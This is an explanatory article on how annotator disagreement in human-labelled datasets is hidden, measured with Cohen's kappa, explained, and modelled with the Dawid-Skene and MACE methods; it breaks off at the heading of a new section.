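# Learning from annotator disagreement in human-labelled data

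## What is annotator disagreement, and how do datasets usually hide it?

Annotator disagreement occurs when several people label the same piece of data and do not all choose the same label. It matters to machine learning because many systems that sort text or images learn from labelled examples, and researchers score them against more labelled examples. When five people separately decide whether a comment is toxic, or whether a photograph shows a street, they quite often give more than one answer, but datasets usually keep only one.

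An *item* is one thing that needs a label, such as a comment or an image. An *annotator* is a person who labels items. Some annotators are experts, but large projects mostly rely on crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the preference data that developers collect to tune chatbots, the item is a pair of responses and the label is the annotator's choice of the better one.

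### From instructions to a gold label

We can follow an item through the process in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) because its creators documented each step. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built it so that a program could learn whether one sentence follows from another (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one definitely false. Paired with the original caption, these became examples of "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" respectively. The corpus contains about 570,000 pairs.

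For roughly a tenth of the pairs, the researchers then asked four more workers to choose among the three labels, which gave each pair five labels including the writer's own. One pair consists of "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". The writer meant the second sentence as neutral, presumably because a costume need not be a fairy costume. Two of the four other workers also chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

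The table below shows the labels for that pair and two others from the same corpus, with items as rows and annotators as columns (E is entailment, N neutral, C contradiction). The checkers are not the same four people in every row.

| Item | Writer | Checker 1 | Checker 2 | Checker 3 | Checker 4 | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer game; men playing a sport | E | E | E | E | E | entailment |
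| Two men smiling; two men laughing at cats | N | N | E | N | N | neutral |
| Costumed woman; woman in fairy costume | N | N | E | C | N | neutral |

The last column holds the *gold label*, the one label that a dataset records as correct for an item. *Aggregation* combines several annotators' labels into a gold label, most commonly by majority vote. In SNLI, a label became gold if at least three of the five annotators chose it. The item about the woman with the umbrella is therefore labelled "neutral", just as it would be if all five annotators had chosen that label.

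All five labels matched for 58.3% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues checked, 2% had no label with three votes, and the remaining 40% or so had a gold label despite at least one dissenting vote. The researchers left the 2% out of their training and test data. MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied text, follows the same rule. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), the paper that introduced it, tells users to keep such pairs out of standard evaluations, so models aren't tested on the items that divided annotators most.

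Datasets can also hide disagreement earlier, by collecting only one label for an item. Nine-tenths of SNLI has only the writer's label. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter describe the usual routine in language research. Researchers write guidelines, have two or more annotators label a sample, measure how well they agree, and revise the guidelines until agreement is good enough. A single annotator then labels each remaining item.

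A gold label need not come from a vote. An expert may instead review the conflicting labels and decide the gold label, which researchers call adjudication. Some gold labels even differ from every annotator's choice. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a photograph from the LabelMe image collection with the gold label "street", although all its annotators chose "inside city". Both labels seem to fit the picture.

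Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) read 591 papers that introduced text datasets for *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*. Among those where aggregation applied, 34% used a majority vote, 14% relied on a skilled person's decision and 1% used a statistical model of the annotators. Another 46% did not clearly report how they had arrived at one label. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 in *The Consensus Trap* and described the field as still treating disagreement mainly as noise to remove with a vote or a statistical model. They oppose this practice, but Klie and colleagues, who do not, also found that majority voting was much more common than any other reported method.

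### What the vote throws away

Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million comments from online forums, keeps more than a gold label for each comment. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. Raters chose among "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". The published toxicity value, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of annotators who judged the comment toxic, according to the *civil comments* page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data.

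Such a fraction is a *soft label*, the share of annotators who chose each label for an item. The umbrella pair's soft label is 0.6 neutral, 0.2 entailment and 0.2 contradiction. For a public competition on the comments, the organisers turned the soft label back into a yes or no. The dataset card, Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, gives the cut-off as 0.5.

If five annotators all call a comment toxic, its soft label is 1.0 and its competition label is "toxic". If they split 3 to 2 on another comment, with the majority calling it toxic, its soft label is 0.6 but its competition label is still "toxic". Changing one vote could flip the second comment to "not toxic", while flipping the first would take three. The competition label hides this difference, so a model trained on it gets the same target for both comments.

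A soft label based on five votes is an imprecise estimate of wider opinion. If annotators split 3 to 2 in favour of calling a comment toxic, the standard 95% interval for the proportion of the wider population who would agree runs from about 15% to 95%. The soft label also doesn't record who cast each vote. If a thousand comments each have a value of 0.6, we can't tell from the labels whether the same two people dissented every time or different people dissented on each comment.

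Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, sort datasets by how much of this information they release. Most release only the gold label. Some release the distribution of votes. A smaller number release each annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier, which is enough to identify the two annotators who regularly dissent, and a few also include annotator details such as age or gender.

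### Cohen's kappa

Many researchers do look at disagreement once, before the vote removes it. In Klie and colleagues' sample, 52% of the publications with human annotators reported some measure of agreement. The plainest is the percentage of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is that people also agree by luck: two annotators who toss coins between "toxic" and "not toxic" will match on about half the comments. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

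κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the chance agreement, which is how often the two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rate of using each label. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose Ann and Ben label the same 100 comments. Both call 30 of them toxic and another 30 not toxic. Ann alone calls 20 toxic, and Ben alone calls the last 20 toxic. They agree on 60 comments, so p_o is 0.60. Each used "toxic" half the time, so by chance they would both say "toxic" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the comments and "not toxic" on another 0.25, which makes p_e 0.50. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. This counts as "slight" agreement on a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977 and that researchers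 still cite.

The 0.20 doesn't show what went wrong. Ben may be careless. If he read 20 comments properly and clicked at random on the other 80, he would match Ann on the 20 and on about half of the 80, or about 60 in total.

Annotators may also disagree because the instructions are vague. Suppose 20 comments quote someone else's insult, 20 are sarcastic, and the guidelines mention neither case. Ann labels the quoted insults toxic and the sarcastic comments non-toxic, Ben does the reverse, and each applies their own rule without error.

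Or 80 of the comments may be ambiguous enough that either label is reasonable, and two careful people, working independently, each label half of them toxic. Apart from chance variation, each explanation produces the same four counts and therefore the same kappa. But the project would have to replace Ben, rewrite the guidelines or keep both labels, depending on which explanation is right.

Real projects run into the same difficulty. Bowman and colleagues discuss the sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", which contradict each other if they describe the same event but are neutral if they describe different events. Annotators who have no rule for such cases must make up their own, and they may choose differently. Klie and colleagues list differences in skill, difficult data and ambiguity as possible reasons for disagreement. *Measuring Annotator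 Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) adds that annotators can form schools of thought about what the guidelines mean.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is, which is unrelated to any of these causes. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree on 10 of 100 comments, five in each direction. If each calls half the comments toxic, kappa is 0.80. If each calls 8% toxic, the overall rate in Civil Comments, p_e rises to about 0.85 and kappa falls to 0.32, even though they still disagree on only ten comments. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automatic extraction of legal reasoning, contains an extreme case. Ratings of the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings fell in one category.

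Kappa can be low even when annotators are accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter give the example of two annotators who are each 90% accurate, on data where one of two labels covers 95% of the items, and calculate a kappa of −0.05. This calculation treats 90% as the rate at which the two agree, which is a little odd. If the annotators err independently, they agree on 82% of items and kappa is about 0.25, which is still low given their accuracy. Kappa can also be high when annotators are inaccurate, since two who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question have a perfect kappa of 1.

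Researchers can also compute kappa between each annotator and the majority vote to see whose judgements the gold labels represent. Prabhakaran and colleagues did this for several datasets. On whether a text expresses disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3, and for positive or negative sentiment about a third of 1,481 annotators had similarly low scores. In the sentiment data, White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a small but statistically significant gap; differences by gender and by politics were not significant. The researchers acknowledge that some low scorers may simply have labelled badly. Disgust is probably also rare in the data, which would lower the scores in the way just described. The gold labels therefore fit some annotators much worse than others, but these figures don't show how much of the misfit comes from different points of view.

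### Two aims

Many people who work with disagreeing labels want to recover the one correct label. They assume that it exists and that the annotations are imperfect reports of it. The correct label is then a latent variable, meaning a quantity that nobody observes directly. The modeller infers it from the annotations, which depend on it. A majority vote is the crudest version of this inference, because it gives every annotator equal weight.

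Others want to predict the spread of labels, such as the share of annotators who would call a new comment toxic. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, divides the field along these lines, into methods that resolve variation and methods that embrace it. She thinks a single truth makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, like "Does this image contain a bird?", but often doesn't for questions like "Is this comment toxic?". Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, surveyed more than 110 works on disagreement in language processing and see the field moving towards predicting label distributions.

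A researcher who looks for one correct label where there are two will count half the annotators as mistaken. One who predicts the spread of labels will reproduce mistakes along with considered opinions. Bowman and colleagues found and deleted random guesses in an early batch of their checks, and soft labels made from that batch would have recorded those guesses as opinions. Both aims require the individual votes, because gold labels alone don't show which annotators were reliable or how the votes were spread.

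## Why do annotators disagree?

Ann and Ben's kappa of 0.20 could have come from a careless annotator, vague guidelines, or comments that support either label. Xu and Jurgens sort the sources of disagreement in much the same way. *Annotator factors* include people's skill, attention, taste and beliefs. *Task factors* are the job's instructions, label set, rating scale, interface, order and pay. *Item factors*, which Xu and Jurgens call data factors, include ambiguous wording, missing context and poor-quality text or images.

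Annotators, task design and the text itself can each cause systematic or random variation. If one annotator labels all swearing toxic, a model can learn that habit from enough of the person's labels. If another occasionally misreads a comment, a model can at best learn how often this happens. Annotators who interpret a vague guideline in two ways will split on every comment it covers, whereas a cramped screen layout just causes stray clicks. An ambiguous sentence tends to divide any large group in similar proportions, while a garbled one may only produce guesses.

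Earlier taxonomies divided the sources of disagreement differently. Basile and colleagues, in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021), named the annotator, the data and the context. According to *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of legal annotation, they used "context" to mean changes in an annotator's state of mind over time. They had no separate category for task design and put task complexity under data. Uma and colleagues later added annotator error and imprecise labelling schemes. Xu and Jurgens object that this later list was based on six datasets, mostly for objective tasks, and so left out who the annotators are.

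### One sarcastic comment

In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) give the tweet "Who knew a side effect of COVID would be gross incompetence" as an example of sarcasm. Suppose five annotators label it toxic or not toxic using the Civil Comments definition and split 3 to 2.

The task may cause the disagreement. The definition doesn't settle whether rudeness about an absent official counts as much as rudeness to another commenter, so annotators have to make up their own rules. The tweet may also look mild to someone who has just read ten slurs.

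Disagreement may also come from differences between annotators. Suppose they are labelling a sarcastic joke that seems to target a politician. One annotator supports the politician and finds the joke disrespectful, another enjoys it, and a third reads too fast and misses the sarcasm. The same person might even answer differently a week later. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time.

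The item contributes to the disagreement too, because it is unclear whose incompetence the tweet's writer means. It could be the government's, the writer's own, or that of the person the writer is replying to. A speaker's tone of voice might make this clear, as might the previous message on Twitter, but the annotators have neither.

These causes depend on one another. Political sympathies matter here partly because the tweet doesn't make its target clear, and the gap in the definition matters only for comments the definition doesn't cover. If asked instead whether the tweet mentions COVID, all five annotators would presumably agree. Xu and Jurgens make the general point that a text can be ambiguous under one formulation of the task but not under another.

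### Difficulty and ambiguity

*Item difficulty* is how hard it is to find the correct label for an item that has one. *Item ambiguity* is the degree to which more than one label is defensible for an item. A faint fracture on an X-ray is an example of difficulty, because the bone is either broken or not, and a better radiologist will be right more often.

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) includes a disagreement that more annotator skill wouldn't resolve. A speaker complains that a place isn't large enough and says "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". Annotators had to judge whether it follows that the place doesn't hold many people. Three chose entailment and two chose contradiction. Both labels are plausible because forty thousand is a lot of people, but perhaps not for a stadium.

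Context can turn an ambiguous item into one with a clear answer. Uma and colleagues reproduce a dialogue in which someone asks to hook an engine up to a boxcar and "send it to Corning". "It" could be the engine or the boxcar, so annotators who see just the opening lines could defend either answer. Several turns later, the speaker wants "it" filled with oranges, which points to the boxcar.

The term "task difficulty" can be misleading. Statistical work on crowdsourcing often calls each item a "task", so the term usually refers to the difficulty of one item, not of the instructions or the interface. Xu and Jurgens list difficulty among the task factors when they describe latent-truth models, which assume one unobserved correct label for each item.

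Difficulty and disagreement also don't always occur together. Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, studied summaries of medical trials in which crowdworkers had marked the phrases describing participants, interventions and outcomes. They scored a sentence as difficult when the workers' markings differed from those of medical experts. Most of the summaries had no expert markings, so they used a trained model's predictions instead.

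The difficulty scores correlated only weakly with agreement among the workers (0.34 for participants, 0.30 for interventions and 0.31 for outcomes), so each measure accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Taken literally, the positive correlation means that workers agreed slightly more on difficult sentences, which is surprising but possible, since they can all miss the same phrase. Errors in the model's predictions may have weakened the correlation, but the two measures also had different effects in training. Weighting training sentences by predicted difficulty raised F1, a combined measure of missed and spurious phrases, by 2.8 to 4.8 points, compared with 0.2 to 1.7 points for predicted agreement.

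People can also agree on ambiguous items. Jiang and de Marneffe examined 124 pairs in which the answer depended on how annotators interpreted a particular word or phrase. On 18% of these, at least 80 of 100 annotators still chose the same label. For instance, 82 accepted that if technological advances come in waves, advances in electronics do too, even though electronics might be an exception.

Even when annotators split, they may all be unsure, or they may be confident in different readings. In one pair, Sir James nods after someone calls a thing absurd, and the question is whether he thinks it absurd. Sixty-three annotators chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that each annotator may have thought it likely, but not certain, that Sir James agreed. In the example of the forty thousand people, annotators may each have been quite sure of their answer but have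 read the example differently. The soft label alone doesn't show which kind of split occurred.

### How the task changes the labels

The clearest evidence that instructions matter comes from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three equal groups, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

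The first group had to say whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Pairs of annotators agreed 73.9% of the time on average, and Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two annotators, was 0.20. The second group received detailed guidelines and had to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Agreement was higher, at 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15. Asking about criteria therefore did little by itself, and the second group's higher agreement came from the detailed guidelines.

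Both groups labelled the same posts and annotators were assigned to groups at random, so instructions could remove most of the disagreement seen in the first group. The second group's own beliefs presumably varied just as much, but its annotators did not report them.

Aiming for high agreement can also make labels less valid. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how a university team classified television programmes by their violence and concentrated on making its coders agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do.

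Longer guidelines do not always resolve disagreement. Uma and colleagues describe attempts to label words by part of speech, where more and more detailed guidelines failed to settle some cases, such as whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective. Experts and non-experts disagreed over the same constructions.

Annotators also respond to what they think a label is for. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. They were less willing to say that someone had broken the rule than that the relevant features were present. If a project doesn't explain the purpose of its labels, annotators may disagree because some imagine a penalty and others don't.

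#### Layout and order

Screen layout has a smaller effect, but it can change labels even when the definitions stay fixed. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 annotators label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language; a tweet could be labelled as both. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts and collected three labels per tweet in each layout.

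| Layout | Labels of hate speech | Labels of offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

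The single screen produced the fewest positive labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. When annotators went through the whole batch twice, each question got more positive labels if it came first. Tiredness in the second round is one possible reason. Kern and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

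Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the classifier trained on single-screen labels was right 77.2% of the time (averaged over the two classes) on test labels from all five layouts, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. But the classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on those from other layouts. Layout therefore matters more for measuring how common hate speech is than for building a working classifier.

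The order in which annotators see the items can also affect their labels. While re-labelling texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that several very subjective texts in a row made the next one seem more objective. This is one person's impression, but the paper also cites order effects in ratings of emotion and of product reviews, and in labels of hate speech and offensive language (Beck and colleagues' *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, 2024). If everyone sees the items in the same order, the effect pushes all the labels for an item in the same direction, and nobody notices. Shuffling the items separately for each annotator, as the Estonian project did, makes the bias show up as disagreement.

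#### Scales and choices

Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that labels vary more on finer rating scales than on a yes-or-no choice. Part of this is arithmetic, because annotators who rate a comment's toxicity 4 and 5 out of 5 disagree on the full scale but agree if the project counts every rating of 4 or above as toxic. That cut-off can also exaggerate a small difference, because it turns ratings of 3 and 4 into opposite labels.

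Projects that compare chatbot responses can ask annotators to rate each response or to choose between two. Xu and Jurgens report that Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found that these methods capture related but distinct judgements. For example, a strict annotator who rates two responses 2 and 3 and a lenient one who rates them 4 and 5 disagree about both scores but prefer the same response. Two annotators who would both rate each response 4 agree on the scores but may disagree if they have to choose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements in preference data come from sources such as underspecified tasks and response style.

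Even so, Xu and Jurgens find that few models of disagreement represent the task at all. One reason is probably that most datasets come from a single set of instructions and a single interface, so a model cannot learn how these affect the labels. That would require data like Kern and colleagues' tweets, in which annotators labelled the same items under several designs.

### Which causes are most common?

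Some researchers have coded why people disagreed, item by contested item. Jiang and de Marneffe did this for 510 sentence pairs from the inference corpus MultiNLI. For 450 of the pairs, exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed, and other researchers had since collected 100 labels per pair. The other 60 had no majority label.

They distinguished ten reasons in three classes. The most common reason was an inference that is probable but not certain, like the one from Sir James's nod, which alone explained 29% of the pairs in the first round of coding. Wording that leaves a term open, like "many", alone explained 17%. Other disagreements came from gaps in the guidelines, such as having no rule for when two sentences may or may not describe the same person. Others came from annotators' behaviour, such as overlooking small additions. For example, 97 of 100 annotators accepted "58%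 of Columbia/HCA's beds are empty, said the report" although the original sentence doesn't mention a report.

Sandri and colleagues classified 2,574 tweets by why crowdworkers disagreed about whether they were offensive. Five crowdworkers had labelled each tweet, and at least one had disagreed with the majority. The researchers attributed the disagreement to subjectivity in 66% of the tweets, ambiguity (including sarcasm and wordplay) in 20%, and missing information in 14%. They attributed it to sloppy annotation in only 12 tweets, or 0.5%.

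The table below groups both sets of results by source. The figures for Jiang and de Marneffe count every reason they gave for the pairs with 100 labels. Those for Sandri and colleagues count only the main reason for each tweet, although about 40% of the tweets had more than one.

| Source | Jiang and de Marneffe (inference) | Sandri and colleagues (offensive language) |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 68% | 34% |
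| Task | 20% | no such category |
| Annotator | 12% | 66% |

Beliefs plausibly matter more for labelling offensive tweets about Covid, elections and Black Lives Matter than for labelling inferences between sentences. But neither team asked the annotators why they chose their labels. Trained linguists inferred the reasons from the texts, and they sometimes disagreed too, with two coders reaching a kappa of 0.59 on a sample of the tweets.

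This method probably undercounts carelessness. Sandri and colleagues inferred personal bias when a tweet was about a divisive topic, so an accidental click on a tweet about Donald Trump could easily be mistaken for a political judgement. An accidental label is recognisable only when no sensible person would have chosen it. The crowdworkers had also passed strict quality checks, which removed many careless people in advance.

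The 66% may also include task factors. Swearing was a frequent reason for disagreement within subjectivity, since some annotators find swear words offensive in themselves and others don't. A guideline on casual swearing might have settled many of those cases, much as the detailed guidelines did for Röttger and colleagues.

### Error, variation or perspective

Treating disagreement as error is most justified when a question has one clearly correct answer. Kraus and Kroll's example is counting how often the name Susan appears in a document. Anyone who gets a different number has miscounted, and keeping the wrong count adds nothing useful. They argue that subjective tasks also contain some errors of this kind, so they reject the idea that every label in such a task is equally valid.

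Disagreement can also signal a problem on some subjective questions. A social media company has to apply one content policy to everybody, whatever its moderators think. Röttger and colleagues argue that disagreement is useful under such a policy because it shows that either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the standard and object to it, which is harder when the standard is whatever most annotators felt.

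Plank starts from items on which several labels are plausible. She prefers the term *human label variation* because "disagreement" suggests that the labels can't all be right. The term excludes errors such as slips of attention. In support, she cites a study of inference by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) likewise urges researchers to model the coexisting interpretations of an ambiguous sentence. If a sentence has two readings, a model trained on a single gold label learns something false about it. Someone still has to decide which labels are plausible, though, and Plank says that researchers have largely overlooked the problem of separating errors from real variation.

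Perspectivists care about who gave each label as well as which labels are plausible. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile distinguish weak perspectivism, which collects many views but may still combine them into one label, from strong perspectivism, which keeps them all for training or testing. They point out that a majority vote can misrepresent even experts. When 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, none matched the majority on more than 89% of them. The resulting gold labels therefore didn't match any one radiologist's full set of judgements, though some of the disagreements may have been plain mistakes.

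Fleisig and colleagues make the stronger argument for keeping annotators' differing perspectives. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. If a comment is about a community that only one of five annotators belongs to, that person may understand it best. If the other four misread it in the same way, a majority vote will record their mistake as the correct label.

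Keeping everyone's perspective is expensive, however. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of opinion on an item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and they cite a study that recruited 641 people to label just 15 texts. Fleisig and colleagues note that demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement, so choosing annotators by group isn't a reliable way to manage with fewer.

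They also accept that perspectivists must still catch spam and inattention. One check they recommend is mixing in clear-cut items on which no reasonable person could disagree. A suitable item would be the tweet "In a singular voice, art across the world", which Sandri and colleagues found labelled "offensive".

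## How can a model estimate who is reliable without knowing the right answers?

Projects use annotators because they don't already know the correct label for each comment, so they can't directly check how often each annotator is right and give the more accurate ones more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records. Several doctors had taken histories from the same patients, the histories differed, and nobody knew the true answers. The paper's method estimates the true answers and each doctor's error rates together, and most later methods for weighting annotators build on it.

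### The Dawid and Skene model

This is a latent-truth model, so every item has a single hidden correct label. Each possible label has a prevalence, which is the share of items for which it is correct. The model gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probability that they give each label for each true label. Here is one for an invented annotator who is quick to call comments toxic:

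| True label | Says "toxic" | Says "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Not toxic | 0.30 | 0.70 |

This annotator is 14 times as likely to say "not toxic" about a non-toxic comment as about a toxic one (0.70 against 0.05), so a "not toxic" label is strong evidence that the comment is non-toxic. A "toxic" label is weaker evidence, because the annotator is only about 3 times as likely to give it to a toxic comment as to a non-toxic one. A single accuracy score would not show this difference.

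The model also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, which means that we can multiply their probabilities. Suppose annotator A is 90% accurate on both kinds of comment, B and C are 60% accurate, and half of all comments are toxic. A calls a comment toxic, while B and C call it not toxic. If the comment is toxic, A is right and the others are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it isn't toxic, the probability of the same three labels is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Since the prior is even, Bayes' rule gives

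P(toxic) = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

A majority vote would label the comment "not toxic", but A's label outweighs the majority's. A's label multiplies the odds of "toxic" by 9, and each opposing label from someone like B divides them by 1.5, so it would take six such annotators to outweigh A.

A model can also overrule the majority when one category is more common or when annotators make some errors more often than others. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose category 1 and a more accurate one chooses category 2, which covers 80% of items. The probability of category 1 is only 0.11. It would still be only 0.34 if the categories were equally common, so the annotators' error patterns are enough to overrule the majority on their own.

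An annotator who says "toxic" 90% of the time, regardless of the comment, provides no information, because both rows of their matrix are the same and their labels cancel out of the calculation. But an annotator who is always wrong on a yes-or-no question is as informative as one who is always right, as long as the model has the correct matrix for them.

For a whole dataset, the likelihood of the observed labels is

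L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here πₖ is the prevalence of label k, yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave item i, and θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) is the probability that annotator j gives that label when the true label is k. For each item, the formula adds up the probability of its labels under every possible true label, then multiplies the results across items. The inner product includes only the annotators who labelled the item, so annotators don't all have to label every item. Fitting the model means finding the prevalences and confusion matrices that maximize L.

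### Why agreement reveals accuracy

The example gave the accuracies of A, B and C in advance, but the model has to infer them from who agrees with whom. If annotators err independently, accurate ones will agree with other people more often than inaccurate ones. The model therefore gives more weight to annotators who agree with others across many items, and it keeps that weight on items where nobody else agrees with them.

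We can estimate how reliable A, B and C are with simple algebra. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. A and C also agree 58% of the time, while B and C agree only 52% of the time. We can measure all three rates without knowing any of the correct labels.

An annotator's "edge" is twice their accuracy minus one, so someone who guesses at random has an edge of 0 and someone who is always right has an edge of 1. For any two annotators, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their edges. That product is 0.16 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of A's edge. A's edge is therefore 0.8, and A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 60% for both B and C.

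This wouldn't work with only A and B, because one agreement rate can't determine two accuracies. Even with all three, an edge of −0.8 for A fits just as well. In that solution, A is 10% accurate, B and C are 40% accurate, and every true label is the opposite of what we thought. We can't rule this out from agreement alone, so we have to assume that annotators are mostly better than chance or check a few items ourselves.

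We also need many items. With 100 comments, each agreement rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so random variation could easily hide the gap between 58% and 52%.

### Expectation-maximisation

Real projects have many annotators, each of whom labels a different subset of the items, so there is no such neat solution. Dawid and Skene used *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the annotators:

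1. Start with a guess at each item's true label, usually its soft label. A comment that one annotator in three calls toxic starts with a probability of 1/3.
2. Estimate the prevalences and confusion matrices as if these probabilities were correct. The comment counts as one third of a toxic comment and two thirds of a non-toxic one. An annotator's rate of spotting toxic comments is the total probability of "toxic" over the comments they called toxic, divided by the total over all the comments they labelled. This is the maximisation step.
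3. Use the new matrices and prevalences to recalculate each item's probabilities with Bayes' rule, as in the example above. This is the expectation step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose A, B and C label so many comments that A agrees with B and with C at a rate of exactly 58%, while B and C agree with each other at a rate of exactly 52%. The first maximisation step estimates A's accuracy at 72% and the other two's at 70%, because A agrees with them slightly more than they agree with each other. At these values the majority still wins whenever A stands alone. But each round widens the gap, and by about the eleventh, A's label is the more probable one. The estimates then take hundreds more rounds to approach 90% and 60%, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

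EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. Researchers therefore often run it from several starting points and keep the best result. They also usually add a small fraction to every count in step 2. Otherwise, if an annotator had labelled just two toxic comments, both correctly, the model would assign zero probability to that annotator missing one.

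### Modelling guesses

Some crowdworkers click through items without reading them, to earn more. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) modelled this behaviour in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation). In their model, an annotator copies the true label with a fixed probability and otherwise picks a label out of personal habit, regardless of the item. For example, someone who copies the true label half the time and otherwise always picks "toxic" will be right about every toxic comment and half of the others.

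With four possible labels, a confusion matrix has 12 free probabilities per annotator, whereas MACE has four. Having fewer makes MACE easier to fit, but requires assuming that annotators who try are always right, which Hovy and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The model doesn't describe a careful annotator who regularly confuses two particular labels well.

MACE was tested on three Mechanical Turk tasks that experts had also labelled: judging whether one sentence follows from another, putting events in order, and choosing the meaning of a word. Each item had ten annotations. The trust scores from the best version of MACE correlated with the annotators' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91 on every task. An annotator's average Cohen's kappa with the others correlated with accuracy at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13 respectively. The 0.13 comes from the word-meaning task, where nearly everyone correctly chose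 the same few labels, so it is another case of kappa giving misleading results when one label dominates.

The gains in label accuracy were much smaller. MACE labelled 93% of the sentence pairs correctly, compared with 90% for majority voting. It scored 94% against 93% on the order of events, and both methods reached 99% on word meanings. Each item had ten annotations, most of them sensible, so majority voting left few errors to correct. Majority voting does worse when good annotators are scarce, and in simulations with many spammers, MACE needed far fewer good annotators than majority voting did.

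MACE also estimates how certain each label is. When Hovy and colleagues left out the quarter of sentence pairs with the least certain labels, accuracy on the rest rose to 98%. This helps anyone who prefers a smaller, cleaner dataset, although the dropped items may well be the ambiguous ones.

### Annotators with few labels

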